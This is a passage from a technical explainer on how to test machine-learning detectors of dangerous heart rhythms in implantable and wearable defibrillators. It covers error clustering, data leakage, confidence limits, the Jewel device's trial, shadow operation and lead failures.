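This approach fits current devices, because every inappropriate treatment in the head-to-head study was linked to a rhythm from above the ventricles. The most common were regular fast rhythms with one atrial beat for each ventricular beat, followed by atrial fibrillation and flutter. About 1.5 in 100 patients in that study received inappropriate treatment each year. To match that rate, a learned detector could misclassify at most 1.5% of SVT episodes if each patient had one a year, or 0.4% if each had four.

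### Missed VF and the cost of waiting

The same reasoning applies to VF. Suppose a network recognises 95% of VF windows and the device needs three in a row. If errors are independent, the average number of windows it must wait for is

(1 − 0.95³) / (0.95³ × 0.05) = 3.3,

or 16.6 seconds. There is a 14% chance that the device has not detected the VF after 15 seconds, a 1.4% chance after 30 seconds, and only about a 0.01% chance after a minute. An occasional error delays the shock but hardly ever prevents it.

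VF usually starts partway through a window, and if that window doesn't count, the patient waits another 2.5 seconds on average. Charging the capacitors adds eight or nine seconds, so the shock comes almost half a minute after the VF began.

The device detects VF faster if it needs only three of the latest four windows to indicate VF, rather than three in a row. It then detects 98.6% of VF within 20 seconds of the start of the first full window, compared with 90% under the stricter rule. If errors were independent, this would triple the false detections in the earlier example, but only to about 0.02 per patient-year. Overlapping the windows also saves time, because three five-second windows that start 0.6 seconds apart cover only 6.2 seconds of signal. However, neighbouring windows then share most of their signal, so their errors are even less independent.

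None of these rules helps if the network classifies a patient's VF as harmless throughout, which may happen if the waves are unusually small or unlike anything in the training data. The risk can also grow as the VF waves shrink, so a network that misses VF in the first 30 seconds may be less likely to detect it in the next 30.

The yearly rate of missed arrhythmias is the yearly number of dangerous episodes times the chance of misclassifying a whole episode. In the head-to-head study, 13% to 15% of patients received appropriate treatment over a median of 2.4 years, or roughly 5 or 6 in 100 per year. If 100 patients have 5 dangerous episodes a year and the network misses 2% of them, it misses one episode a year for every 1,000 patients. That is far below the rate of inappropriate shocks in the earlier example, but each miss may be fatal. Testing on windows cannot show whether a 2% error rate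 means short delays for many patients or no treatment for a few.

### Errors concentrated in a few patients

Errors can also recur from one episode to the next, because a person's SVT often follows the same route through the heart and looks similar each time. If the SVT occurs monthly and a network misclassifies it as VT each time, the patient could receive 12 inappropriate shocks a year. If that patient were one of 100 and the others received no inappropriate shocks, the average would be 0.12 per patient-year. The average would be the same if 12 patients received one shock each, which is still bad but much easier for a patient to live with than 12 shocks.

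A network that recognises 98% of VF windows in every patient is reasonably safe with a persistence rule. One that recognises every window in 98 patients and none in the other two has the same average, but leaves those two unprotected for as long as they rely on it. The generalization score in the 2023 TinyML contest can reveal this difference because it counts the patients in whom a network does well.

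Many causes of error are specific to particular patients. In the study by Sanders and colleagues, doctors reported oversensing of the heart's own signals in 74 of 643 patients, including 38 in whom the device had counted T waves as heartbeats. The oversensing caused no adverse event in 65 of the 74. But a tall T wave or an awkward lead position can last for years, so a network that mishandles the resulting signal may do so repeatedly.

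*A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* describes a network that classifies recordings from atrial alerts as a true atrial arrhythmia, noise or far-field oversensing, in which the atrial lead picks up ventricular beats. In a test on 4,271 recordings from 116 patients at an outside hospital, the network made only two errors among the recordings it classified with more than 95% confidence. But 3,125 of the 4,271 recordings, all of them true arrhythmias, came from just six patients, so it matters a lot whether results are counted by recording or by patient.

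The researchers also combined this test with those at the other hospitals and repeatedly drew one recording of each available type per patient, so that each patient counted equally. The network then recognised 98.3% of true atrial arrhythmias but only 57.1% of far-field oversensing. The second figure is imprecise, because only 30 patients had far-field oversensing, and it includes recordings that the network would have left to clinicians. Even so, the two errors in thousands of recordings were a poor guide to how the network would perform in those 30 patients.

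### How test sets inflate scores

A test can also make a network look better than it is if the training and test data are too similar. Suppose researchers cut recordings into five-second windows that start 0.6 seconds apart, then randomly assign 80% of the windows to training and 20% to testing. About 96% of the test windows will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and each neighbour shares most of its signal with the test window. The network can do well by matching test windows to nearly identical training examples, which it can't do with a new arrhythmia.

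Keeping each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set removes the overlap between them, but the network can still recognise patients it was trained on unless the data are split by patient, as in the TinyML contest. Overlapping windows are fine for training, as long as they are not counted as independent evidence in testing. Jia, Wang and colleagues, for example, used them only for training.

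Many researchers still use recordings from the same patients for both training and testing. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covered 122 papers, most of them highly cited, and found that only a minority properly accounted for patient separation and hardware limits. The industry standard for testing these algorithms does not specify how to split the data. It also recommends leaving out segments containing VF, the rhythm that an ICD most needs to detect.

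The effect appears in recordings from inside the heart as well as from the skin. *Computer-aided detection of arrhythmogenic sites in post-ischemic ventricular tachycardia* tested classifiers on electrograms that doctors record inside the heart to find the tissue responsible for VT. The classifiers' accuracy and sensitivity fell when the researchers left each test patient out of the training data.

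### A classifier for treated episodes

In *Implementation of Machine Learning to Improve Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Detection Algorithms*, Newell, Callaway and colleagues (2024) came closer to the clinical problem by studying treatments that ICDs had delivered. The 54 treated episodes came from 49 cases, all in people with heart failure. Two specialists had judged 42 of the treatments appropriate and 12 inappropriate.

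The researchers digitised printed electrograms and copied the intervals between beats by hand. For each episode they calculated two scores, one from six measures of timing and one from three measures of the signal's complexity and frequency. They then fitted a straight or curved boundary between appropriate and inappropriate treatments. They tried using the last 16 intervals before treatment and also four overlapping windows of ten intervals each.

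The curve had the lowest error, 2.4%, in the window closest to treatment. It misclassified 2 of the 54 episodes, which is 3.7%, but the 2.4% matches the average of the error rates in the two groups, 2 of 42 and 0 of 12. In both errors, the classifier would have withheld appropriate treatment, leaving 2 of the 42 dangerous arrhythmias, almost 5%, untreated. The straight line, applied to the last 16 intervals, also made two errors, but both would have led to unnecessary treatment. In the earliest window, the line made 11 errors and the curve made 8.

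Newell and colleagues compare their result with errors of up to 25% in recent studies of ICDs. The two percentages are not comparable, because the 25% is the share of delivered shocks that were inappropriate, not the share of rhythms that an ICD misclassifies. The share of inappropriate shocks also depends on how often patients have real VT and VF.

More seriously, the study fitted the boundary and measured its errors on the same 54 episodes, so it does not show how the method would work on new ones. An ICD had also treated every episode, so the data contain no VF that a device missed and no SVT for which its discriminators correctly withheld therapy.

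It is also unclear how much the new measures added. Successive intervals differed by about 14 ms in the appropriately treated episodes and 86 ms in the others. An ICD's regularity rule uses much the same difference and might have told many of these episodes apart if doctors had switched it on at those heart rates.

### Networks adjusted to one patient

If errors are concentrated in particular patients, one remedy is to adjust the network to each patient. *Personalized Deep Learning for Ventricular Arrhythmias Detection on Medical IoT Systems*, an early attempt from 2020, reported a 6.6% reduction in the inappropriate shock rate. Some of the system's designers worked for Singular Medical, an ICD company.

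The system has a small network in the implant and a more powerful wearable computer. When the implant's network classifies a two-second window with low confidence, it sends the window to the wearable. The wearable classifies both that window and a skin ECG recorded at the same time, and returns whichever result has the higher confidence. A server adjusts the networks to the patient.

The researchers first trained the network on recordings from electrodes on the skin, then tested the system on the Ann Arbor Electrogram Libraries, a collection that ICD manufacturers use to test their algorithms. It contained 198 dangerous and 273 harmless events. They divided the windows from each event into three groups, used two to adjust the network and tested it on the third. The network had therefore trained on other parts of the same events.

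The reported 6.6% is the difference, in percentage points, between two specificities. The system did not flag 97.4% of harmless events, compared with 90.8% for a simulation of conventional ICD rules. False detections fell from about 25 of the 273 events to 7, a relative reduction of about 72%. This result cannot be converted into shocks per patient-year, because no patient received a shock in this test and the recordings do not show how often such events happen in a year.

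Jia, Wang and colleagues used the same collection a year later, with a stricter test and no wearable. They kept the test patients out of the initial training and used a form of meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that adapt well to a new person. In its simplest form, each round of training has two steps. Starting from weights φ, the program first adapts them to a small set of practice windows:

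θ = φ − α∇L_practice(φ).

Here *L* measures the network's errors, ∇L is the direction in which they grow fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The program then measures the errors of the adapted weights θ on other windows from the same patients, and changes the starting weights to reduce them:

φ_new = φ − β∇L_check(θ).

The starting weights therefore only need to work well after adaptation. The researchers adapted them to each test patient using ten seconds of a dangerous rhythm and ten seconds of a harmless one.

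| Detector | What it had from the test patients | Dangerous events detected | Harmless events left alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 system, not adjusted | Nothing | 90.9% | 79.9% |
| 2020 comparison network, implant only | Other parts of the same events | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| 2020 system, adjusted | Other parts of the same events | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| 2021 ordinary network, not adjusted | Nothing | 92.3% | 95.4% |
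| 2021 meta-learning network, adjusted | Ten seconds of each kind of rhythm | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Simulated ICD rules, 2021 | Rate limits tuned to the patient | 97.2% | 91.0% |

Without data from the patient, both networks missed more of the dangerous events than the simulated ICD did, and the 2020 system also gave more false detections. However, the simulation does not fully represent a modern device, because the descriptions of it mention rate zones and interval limits but not the comparison of beat shapes that current ICDs use to recognise SVT.

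The 2021 results also show why window accuracy is misleading. The adjusted network correctly classified 96.0% of harmless windows, only slightly more than the ordinary network's 94.4%, but false detections fell from about ten events to one. Adjustment seems to have removed the errors that lasted through whole events and left many of the scattered ones, which the persistence rule then filtered out.

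These are the best results of the studies described here, but they depend on adjusting the network with twenty seconds of signal from the start of the patient's recorded events. The researchers then tested it on the patient's remaining windows, including the rest of those events. In practice, doctors would have to record a dangerous rhythm at implantation, probably by causing one. A network adjusted to VF caused in the clinic could still miss VF that arises later, as eight of the devices in Thøgersen's cases did.

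The harmless example, a recording of the patient's normal rhythm, may also do little to help the network recognize an SVT that first appears three years later. If doctors cannot obtain suitable recordings, the patient may be worse off than with an ordinary network, because the meta-learning network was the less accurate of the two before adaptation.

### Tests at hospitals that supplied no training data

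Even when the training and test recordings come from different patients, they may be similar in other ways if they all come from the same hospital, where doctors may favour certain devices, settings and lead positions. The network for atrial alerts passed a test at an outside hospital, but all its recordings came from Biotronik devices, and it did not have to distinguish VT from SVT. Before the researchers combined their four networks into one, the networks differed in how well they recognised noise and far-field oversensing at the outside hospital, probably because each had trained on recordings from different hospitals.

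In *Predicting Ventricular Arrhythmias using Upstream Electrograms from Intracardiac Devices* (2025), Koscova, Merchant and colleagues trained a network to predict arrhythmias, rather than detect them, from 12 seconds of signal recorded before they began. Prediction could give a device time to prepare for an arrhythmia or even prevent it. The team trained the network on subcutaneous ICD recordings from 335 patients at Emory University Hospital and tested it on 209 patients at Stanford.

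At Stanford the network had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 94%, so it still performed well at the new hospital. But only 51 of the 3,712 test recordings came before a dangerous arrhythmia, and 15% of the network's warnings were correct. Such recordings would be far rarer in daily life. A device that classified every 12-second window at this specificity would give about 430 false warnings per patient per day. Many would probably come in runs, as with SVT, so a persistence rule might not remove them.

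## How much testing a life-critical detector needs

A detector can misclassify a whole episode, or every episode in one patient, so a test's strength depends on how many independent episodes it contains. If 100,000 people with ICDs have about 5,000 dangerous episodes a year, roughly the rate in the head-to-head study, a detector with 99% sensitivity misses 50 of them and one with 99.9% sensitivity misses 5. None of the electrogram tests described so far had enough patients to tell these two detectors apart.

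### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses a fraction *p* of dangerous episodes. If the *n* episodes in a test are independent, the chance that it catches all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

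If a detector catches every episode in a test, dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives an approximate upper limit on its miss rate, with 95% confidence. Catching all of 300 episodes puts that limit at 1%, which means a sensitivity above 99%. Showing 99.9% sensitivity takes 3,000 episodes with no misses. The limit is the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with the result, and the true rate may be much lower. For very small tests, the shortcut overstates the limit. With nine episodes it gives 33%, while the exact limit is 28%.

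Each miss raises the number of episodes needed.

| Misses in the test | Upper limit on miss rate | Episodes to show 99% | Episodes to show 99.9% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

A good detector can easily fail the smallest of these tests. One that misses 0.5% of episodes, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 300. A company that plans for exactly 300 episodes is therefore relying on its detector being far better than required. If the detector fails and the company retrains it on the episodes it missed, the next test needs new recordings, because the detector has now been trained on some of the old ones.

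The same arithmetic applies to false detections. A learned detector must classify 200 independent SVT episodes without an error to show that it meets the previous section's 1.5% limit on misclassified episodes. For patients with four episodes a year, the limit is 0.4%, and the detector must classify 750 without an error.

### When one patient supplies many episodes

Episodes from the same patient are not independent, since they often look alike. If each patient contributes *m* episodes, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors in the same patient, the effective number of episodes is

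n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Suppose a detector misses none of 300 episodes, five from each of 60 patients. If ρ is 0, all 300 count as independent and the upper limit is 1%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 100 independent episodes and the limit is 3%. If ρ is 1, meaning the detector gets either all or none of a patient's episodes right, they count as 60 and the limit is 5%. In that case, more recordings from the same 60 patients would not lower the limit.

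Real arrhythmias are concentrated in a few patients. Nägele, Groene and colleagues (2022), in *Experience with a Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillator in 436 Patients*, reviewed 3,135 arrhythmia alarms from 23,527 days of wear. Only 38 were correct, all for VT that stopped by itself, and they came from six patients. Even if a new detector recognised all 38, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 7.6% treating the episodes as independent, or 39% counting each patient's episodes as one. False alarms also recur in the same people. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* reported 3,019 false alarms in 78 of 134 patients, an average of 39 per affected patient.

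The simplest remedy is to use one episode per person, which discards data but makes the rule of three valid. Statisticians can also keep every episode and repeatedly draw patients at random, each with all their episodes, to see how much the result varies. That method fails when the detector has missed nothing, because every draw also has no misses and the result looks certain even with few patients.

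### The American Heart Association's goals

The best-known numerical goals for software that decides whether to deliver a shock come from a 1997 statement by an American Heart Association (AHA) task force, which wrote them for automated external defibrillators. FDA used them to judge the learned detector in the Jewel, the defibrillator worn on the skin. The table lists the goals and the Jewel's results, both from FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025). The percentages are sensitivity for VF and VT, and specificity for the other rhythms.

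| Rhythm | Recordings required | Goal | Goal for lower confidence limit | Jewel recordings | Jewel result | Jewel lower limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coarse VF | 200 | Over 90% | Over 87% | 203 | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Rapid VT | 50 | Over 75% | Over 67% | 53 | 100% | 95.1% |
| Normal rhythm | 100 | Over 99% | Over 97% | 135 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | 30 | Over 95% | Over 88% | 51 | 100% | 95.0% |
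| Asystole | 100 | Over 95% | Over 92% | 100 | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Fine VF | 25 | Report only | None | 133 | 100% | Not required |
| Other VT | 25 | Report only | None | 26 | 100% | Not required |

Coarse VF has large waves and fine VF has small ones. Asystole is the absence of electrical activity, which a shock cannot correct. The other rhythms are atrial fibrillation, SVT, extra ventricular beats, heart block and two slow or fairly slow rhythms.

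The goals are lenient for an implant. A program could miss 19 of 200 recordings of coarse VF and 12 of 50 of rapid VT and still pass. The required confidence limits add little, because a program that barely reaches the main goal with the minimum number of recordings gets limits close to them. They also use a 90% confidence level instead of 95%.

This makes sense for a device that a bystander attaches to someone who has collapsed. The bystander has already judged that something is badly wrong, so the program rarely analyses the heart rhythm of a healthy person going about the day. If it misses VF, the bystander can give chest compressions until the device's next analysis.

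An ICD operates without a bystander and monitors one person for years. With 99% specificity for normal rhythm, it would misclassify about 63,000 five-second windows a year. The AHA goals apply to single recordings and don't measure how errors cluster. They also put SVT, the main cause of inappropriate shocks, in a group of 30 recordings with five other rhythms, so a program could pass after being tested on only a handful of SVTs.

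The goals also set no target for slower VT, which many ICDs have to treat, or for fine VF, although low waves caused many of the missed arrhythmias that Thøgersen and colleagues described. A suitable standard for implants would need separate goals for each of these and for SVT, with whole episodes recorded from the implant's own electrodes. The recordings should include the start of each arrhythmia, because testers cannot measure how long a device takes to detect VF if the recording begins after the VF does.

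### The Jewel's learned detector

The Jewel's detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to measurements from the ECG. Training builds each tree from a different random sample of the data, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest combines their outputs into one decision.

Element Science, the manufacturer, trained the forest and tested it internally on public datasets and its own database. FDA notes that demographic information for the ECG database is limited, so it is hard to check whether the detector had enough examples from women, older people or different ethnic groups.

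The final test was better designed than most of the studies in the previous section. The company collected the 701 test recordings separately from the training data and used only one per person. The recordings came from the Jewel and from external defibrillators with electrodes in the same positions. The detector made four errors, missing one recording of coarse VF and classifying three recordings of asystole as shockable.

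The published lower limits match the Wilson score interval, a standard formula, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%, although the table labels them 90%. They are therefore slightly stricter than the goals require. For rapid VT, the rule of three gives a similar upper limit on the miss rate: 3/53, or 5.7%, compared with 4.9% from the published limit.

The detector missed one of 415 recordings of VF and VT combined, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 1.1%. This is strong evidence that a learned detector can recognise dangerous rhythms in ECGs recorded from the skin. The evidence on false detections is much weaker. The detector made no errors in 135 recordings of normal rhythm, but its true error rate could still be as high as 2.2%, and the Jewel analyses far more than 135 segments a day.

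The device limits the harm from such errors by waiting before it delivers a shock. According to Element Science's *Jewel Patch Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (P-WCD) Instructions for Use* (2025), it must detect at least 49 continuous seconds of a shockable rhythm before the first shock. This delay also gives a patient who is awake time to cancel the shock. An ICD typically detects VF within about ten seconds and has no cancel button. The same random forest would probably cause more inappropriate shocks in an ICD with the usual detection time than it does in the Jewel.

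### The Jewel trial

The main trial ran at 29 US sites from January 2022 to July 2023 and had no control group. Of the 322 people who enrolled, 290 had analysable device data, and these participants wore the device for an average of more than 21 hours a day.

The main measure of effectiveness was the rate of inappropriate shocks, which had to be below 2 per 100 patient-months. The rate was 0.357, with a 98% upper confidence limit of 1.53, so the device passed. VEST, an earlier trial of another wearable defibrillator, found a similar rate of 0.372.

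These rates are based on very few events. *A Patch Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator for Patients at Risk of Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (Hummel, Houmsse and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 shocks, 9 of them appropriate, which leaves 2 inappropriate. Dividing 2 by the published rate gives about 560 patient-months, or 47 patient-years. The analysis counted only each patient's first inappropriate shock, so a patient who received ten would have counted the same as a patient who received one.

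The target of 2 per 100 patient-months would be far too loose for an implant. It equals 24 per 100 patient-years, whereas in the study by Sanders and colleagues 2.7% of ICD patients received an inappropriate shock in the first year. Even the observed rate was 4.3 per 100 patient-years, with an upper limit of about 18. People usually wear the Jewel for about three months, so they may reasonably accept a yearly rate that would be unacceptable to someone with an ICD for ten years.

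The trial did not include sensitivity as an endpoint and required only one successful treatment of a dangerous rhythm. Eight of the nine appropriate shocks succeeded. After the other one failed, hospital staff removed the Jewel and used an external defibrillator. If these nine episodes were independent and the only ones that occurred, the detector could still miss 28% of dangerous arrhythmias.

The appropriate shocks may not have been independent. FDA reports that nine patients had one appropriate shock each, but Clinical Trials Arena's *Element Science's defibrillator patch shows high patient compliance* reports that the eight successful treatments were in six patients. Hummel and colleagues counted nine patients with shocks of either kind. These figures would be consistent if seven patients had appropriate shocks and two others had inappropriate ones. With seven independent patients, the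 upper limit on the miss rate rises to 35%.

Element Science also tested the shock on arrhythmias that doctors had deliberately caused. One shock ended the arrhythmia in 16 of 18 patients (89%, with a lower confidence limit of 65%). *First human safety and effectiveness study of defibrillation with a novel patch* reports that an operator controlled the modified device, so the study provides no evidence about automatic detection. The complete system did detect and treat VF in seven pigs, each of which received 5 to 12 shocks.

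### The study FDA required after approval

FDA approved the Jewel but concluded that a robust further study was needed because the sample was small, arrhythmias are rare and the device uses machine learning. The approval order, FDA (2025), requires the company to measure how often the detector recognises VT and VF in everyday use, and suggests collecting at least 200 such events. The company must also report the rate of false alarms, including how many patients cancelled and how many led to a shock. The company proposed to send reports every six months for two years and then annually.

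The company plans to enroll 6,330 patients, according to the study's registration as reproduced in Syfrah (2025) and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Jewel P-WCD Post-Approval Study (PAS)*. That is consistent with the earlier trial, which had 9 events in 290 patients. At that rate, 200 events would require about 6,400 patients. The study was planned to start in January 2026, and the company expects to finish collecting the main data in October 2029. FDA's table of required studies, which includes approvals up to August 2026, lists the study as ongoing. No results appear to have been released yet.

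If the detector catches all 200 events and they are independent, the study will show a sensitivity above 98.5%. Two misses would lower that bound to about 97%, and repeated events in the same patients would lower it further. The registration defines the main result as the percentage of VT and VF events that the Jewel detects, but doesn't explain how the company will find the events the Jewel misses. If the company relies on the device's own detections, it will overestimate sensitivity.

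### Recorded libraries and arrhythmias caused in hospital

For an implant, the cheapest evidence comes from libraries of recorded electrograms. A company can run a learned detector and the current ICD rules on the same signals, then repeat the test after every software change. Manufacturers hold large collections, such as the 564,353 episodes that Wilkoff and colleagues used. A library can therefore supply 3,000 dangerous episodes from different patients, which no other method can do quickly.

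But the rhythms that current ICDs miss are rare in these libraries, because devices seldom store what they don't detect. A learned detector could therefore score 99.9% on a library while missing the same VF that current devices miss. The rule of three doesn't correct for this, because it accounts for chance variation in sampling and assumes that the sample represents the patients. A recording also ends or changes when the original device delivers treatment, so it may not show what a slower detector would have done next.

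Doctors can collect VF recordings more directly by inducing VF at implantation, with the patient sedated and an external defibrillator ready. Because they know exactly when the VF began, they can measure how long the device takes to respond as well as check whether it responds. The test also covers every step from the patient's electrodes to the shock. A study of 300 people, with one induced episode each, could satisfy the rule of three within months.

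Its result would apply only to induced VF, though, and devices in Thøgersen's cases passed such tests but failed later. In an induced episode, the heart starts with a good oxygen supply, and doctors end the VF quickly if the device fails. Inducing VF can reveal a badly placed lead or a detector that fails on new signals. It cannot establish 99.9% sensitivity for the VF that follows 20 minutes of untreated VT, and it provides little evidence about inappropriate shocks in daily life.

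### Running a new detector without letting it treat

A company can avoid some of these problems through shadow operation, in which the learned detector runs in a working device and records its decisions while the existing rules continue to control treatment. As patients exercise, sleep and have SVT, the detector encounters the ordinary signals that short test recordings leave out.

*A wearable cardioverter defibrillator with a low false alarm rate* describes a similar test of Kestra's wearable defibrillator, the ASSURE. For 30 days, 130 people who already had ICDs also wore the ASSURE, with its detection switched on but its shocks and alarms switched off. The investigators reviewed the episodes from both devices. The ASSURE recorded 163 episodes. Only 4 were VT or VF, and 121 of the other 159 involved noise.

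The study shows that shadow operation is a good way to find false detections. It produced 159 of them to examine in a month, without a single shock from the device under test. But four dangerous episodes are far too few to measure sensitivity, because even a detector that caught all four could have a true miss rate of 53%.

Inside an ICD, shadow operation also needs a way to find arrhythmias that both detectors missed. Suppose the existing rules detect 950 dangerous episodes and the learned detector detects 960, with 920 detected by both. If their misses were independent, the existing rules would have caught about 96% of all episodes, since they caught 920 of the learned detector's 960. The true total would then be about 991. The two detectors found 990 between them, so both would have missed only about one.

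The two detectors would probably not miss episodes independently, because low-amplitude waves or a damaged lead affect both at once. The number of episodes that both miss could therefore be much higher than an estimate that assumes independence. To find these episodes, the device could save short recordings at random times, and doctors could read its memory after every death. Random recordings will rarely coincide with ventricular fibrillation, so reading the memory after deaths is more important.

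Shadow operation also can't show what happens when the new detector takes control. If the existing rules deliver pacing after 8 seconds, nobody can tell whether a learned detector that needed 12 seconds would have responded in time. If the learned detector would have treated an SVT by mistake, the shadow record shows the false detection but not whether pacing would have ended the SVT or set off a worse arrhythmia. Shadow operation also uses memory and battery power in a patient who gets no benefit from it.

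### How many patient-years a trial needs

Only a trial in which the learned detector controls treatment can measure its effect on shocks and deaths. The size of such a trial depends mainly on how often dangerous arrhythmias occur:

patient-years = episodes needed / episodes per patient-year.

At the head-to-head study's rate of about 5 episodes per 100 ICD patients a year, observing 300 independent episodes takes 6,000 patient-years, for example 3,000 people followed for two years. Observing 3,000 episodes takes 60,000 patient-years.

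People with wearable defibrillators are often at temporarily high risk, so collecting the same number of episodes takes fewer patient-years. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator in High-Risk Cardiac Patients* (2015), WEARIT-II was a registry of 2,000 people in which, over a median of 90 days, all the events came from 41 patients.

| Patients | Rate per 100 patient-years | Patient-years for 300 episodes | Possible study |
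|---|---:|---:|---|
| ICD patients, one episode each | 5 | 6,000 | 3,000 people for two years |
| WEARIT-II, one episode each | About 8 | 3,600 | 14,600 people for 90 days |
| Jewel trial, all appropriate shocks | About 19 | 1,600 | 9,700 people for two months |

These estimates are rough, and the last one is based on only nine shocks. All the estimates also combine VT and VF. If a quarter of the episodes in ICD patients were VF (an invented figure), a trial would need 24,000 patient-years to observe 300 VF episodes. Event rates also depend on which patients enrol. Burke, Aasbo and colleagues, in *1-Year Prospective Evaluation of Clinical Outcomes and Shocks*, note that the patients in earlier studies of the subcutaneous ICD differed from ordinary ICD populations, so event rates from those studies may not apply to ordinary ICD patients.

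Inappropriate shocks are easier to study because a trial can compare two groups directly. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of patients who receive an inappropriate shock in the first year. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If a learned detector halves the current rate from 2.7% to 1.35%, *n* is about 1,700, so the trial needs about 3,400 people for a year, just over twice as many as MADIT-RIT. It would record only about 170 dangerous episodes, 85 of them in the group with the learned detector. Even if the detector missed none of those 85, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 3.5%. A company could therefore show convincingly that its detector reduces inappropriate shocks without showing whether it misses 1 dangerous arrhythmia in 30 or 1 in 1,000.

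The larger numbers are within reach for a device already on the market. Kestra's required study of the ASSURE enrolled 21,612 people in less than four years, according to MedAxiom's *Largest Real World Study of Wearable Defibrillators Confirms Strong Effectiveness and Safety* (2025). Shadow operation in 20,000 ICDs, the number used in Wilkoff's simulation, would provide 60,000 patient-years of data in three years. Because the new detector's decisions would not affect anyone's treatment, this is the most practical way to look for a miss rate near 0.1% before a trial begins.

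Both kinds of study would have to track deaths closely, since a missed VF may leave no other sign. Chung, Szymkiewicz and colleagues used a national death index to compare the survival of 3,569 people with wearable defibrillators with that of people with ICDs. An index can show that someone died but not whether the device missed VF, so investigators would also need the implant's data.

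## What goes wrong after implantation: changed signals, interference and faulty hardware

A detector that passes its tests must still work for years as the heart, the lead and the electronics change. Reports to FDA give a rough picture of what goes wrong. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists about 137,000 reports on ICDs from the start of 2021 to partway through 2026.

| Problem | Reports that name it |
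|---|---:|
| Oversensing | 34,680 |
| Inappropriate or inadequate shock or stimulation | 22,640 |
| High impedance | 20,731 |
| Battery drained too early | 18,703 |
| Noise in the signal | 18,175 |
| Fracture | 8,184 |
| Undersensing | 6,190 |
| Shock or pacing failed to end the arrhythmia | 1,733 |
| Unexpected reset | 1,228 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1,082 |
| Failure to deliver a shock or stimulation | 878 |

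These figures are not failure rates, because one report can name several problems and many problems go unreported. Oversensing is reported more than five times as often as undersensing, but missed VF is easier to overlook than an unnecessary shock. A better detector could reduce the harm from oversensing, noise and undersensing, but not from a flat battery or a shock that is too weak.

### Damaged leads

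A lead bends with every heartbeat and many arm movements. It most often breaks where the collarbone and first rib squeeze it, according to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* (Crea, Cocuzza and colleagues, 2025). The review reports lead failure rates of 0.6% after one year, 6.5% after five and 16.4% after ten.

When the wire inside a lead breaks, its ends can touch and separate as the heart moves, which produces bursts of sharp spikes. The device counts the spikes as beats and may deliver a shock, then many more because the noise continues. The lead's impedance, its resistance to a small test current, often jumps above 2,000 ohms. If the insulation wears through instead, the lead also picks up noise, but its impedance can drop below 200 ohms.

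Lead-failure algorithms look for these changes in impedance and for intervals too short to be heartbeats. Some also compare the signal between the small electrodes at the tip with the wider signal from the shock coil, because VF appears in both but noise from a broken sensing wire appears only in the first.

*Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks in implantable cardioverter defibrillator* (Lemmermöhle, Lackermair and colleagues, 2022) studied 94 people whose leads had failed. An algorithm or remote monitoring had revealed the failure in 35 of them, and 3 of the 35 (9%) had received inappropriate shocks. Doctors had found the other 59 failures at routine or urgent visits, and 16 of those patients (27%) had received inappropriate shocks. The shocked patients had one shock each in the first group and an average of 11 in the second.

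The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the alerts. The researchers grouped patients by how the failure came to light, so they may have put a patient whose device had an alert function but delivered a shock before raising an alert in the group without alerts. The study was also small and not randomised. Even so, an average of 11 shocks shows how much harm a damaged lead can do before anyone notices.

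A neural network may not recognise lead noise unless its training data included some. The eight rhythm labels in the TinyML contest did not include noise, so a network trained on those recordings has to classify a burst of spikes as either dangerous or harmless. Adding noisy recordings labelled "harmless" would help, but the network could then miss VF in a patient with a broken lead. A network that also receives the coil signal has a better chance of detecting VF despite the noise.

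Leads can also shift out of place, as 1% to 2.7% did in the studies that Crea and colleagues reviewed. If a ventricular lead slips back towards the atrium, it may record signals from both chambers, and the device may count each heartbeat twice.

### Changes in the heart

T-wave oversensing can start long after implantation, because the T wave may grow or the main spike may shrink. High potassium levels, exercise and some inherited heart diseases can make T waves taller. Suppose a patient's heart beats 110 times per minute, or once every 545 ms, and a tall T wave follows each beat by 280 ms. If the device counts each T wave as another beat, it measures intervals of 280 and 265 ms in turn and calculates a rate of 220 beats per minute, which is in the VF zone.

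A network should be able to correct this error, because the waveform still shows a narrow spike followed by a rounded wave. But if the training data contained few tall T waves, the network may mistake the spike and wave for two fast beats.

Low-amplitude VF is more dangerous. Lack of oxygen can shrink the waves, and a scar near the electrode can make every signal smaller. The ordinary counter then misses beats, and a network can fail on the same signal for a different reason. Suppose one unit in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum of 6 for a VF wave and adds a bias of −4, giving an output of 2. If the waves shrink to a third of their height, the sum falls to 2 but the bias stays at −4. The total is then −2, which the unit turns into zero, so it no longer responds to VF.

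Designers can prevent this by scaling every window to the same height before the network analyses it. But scaling enlarges background noise when the heart produces almost no signal, and the noise may look like VF. A safer design might give the network both the scaled signal and its original height.

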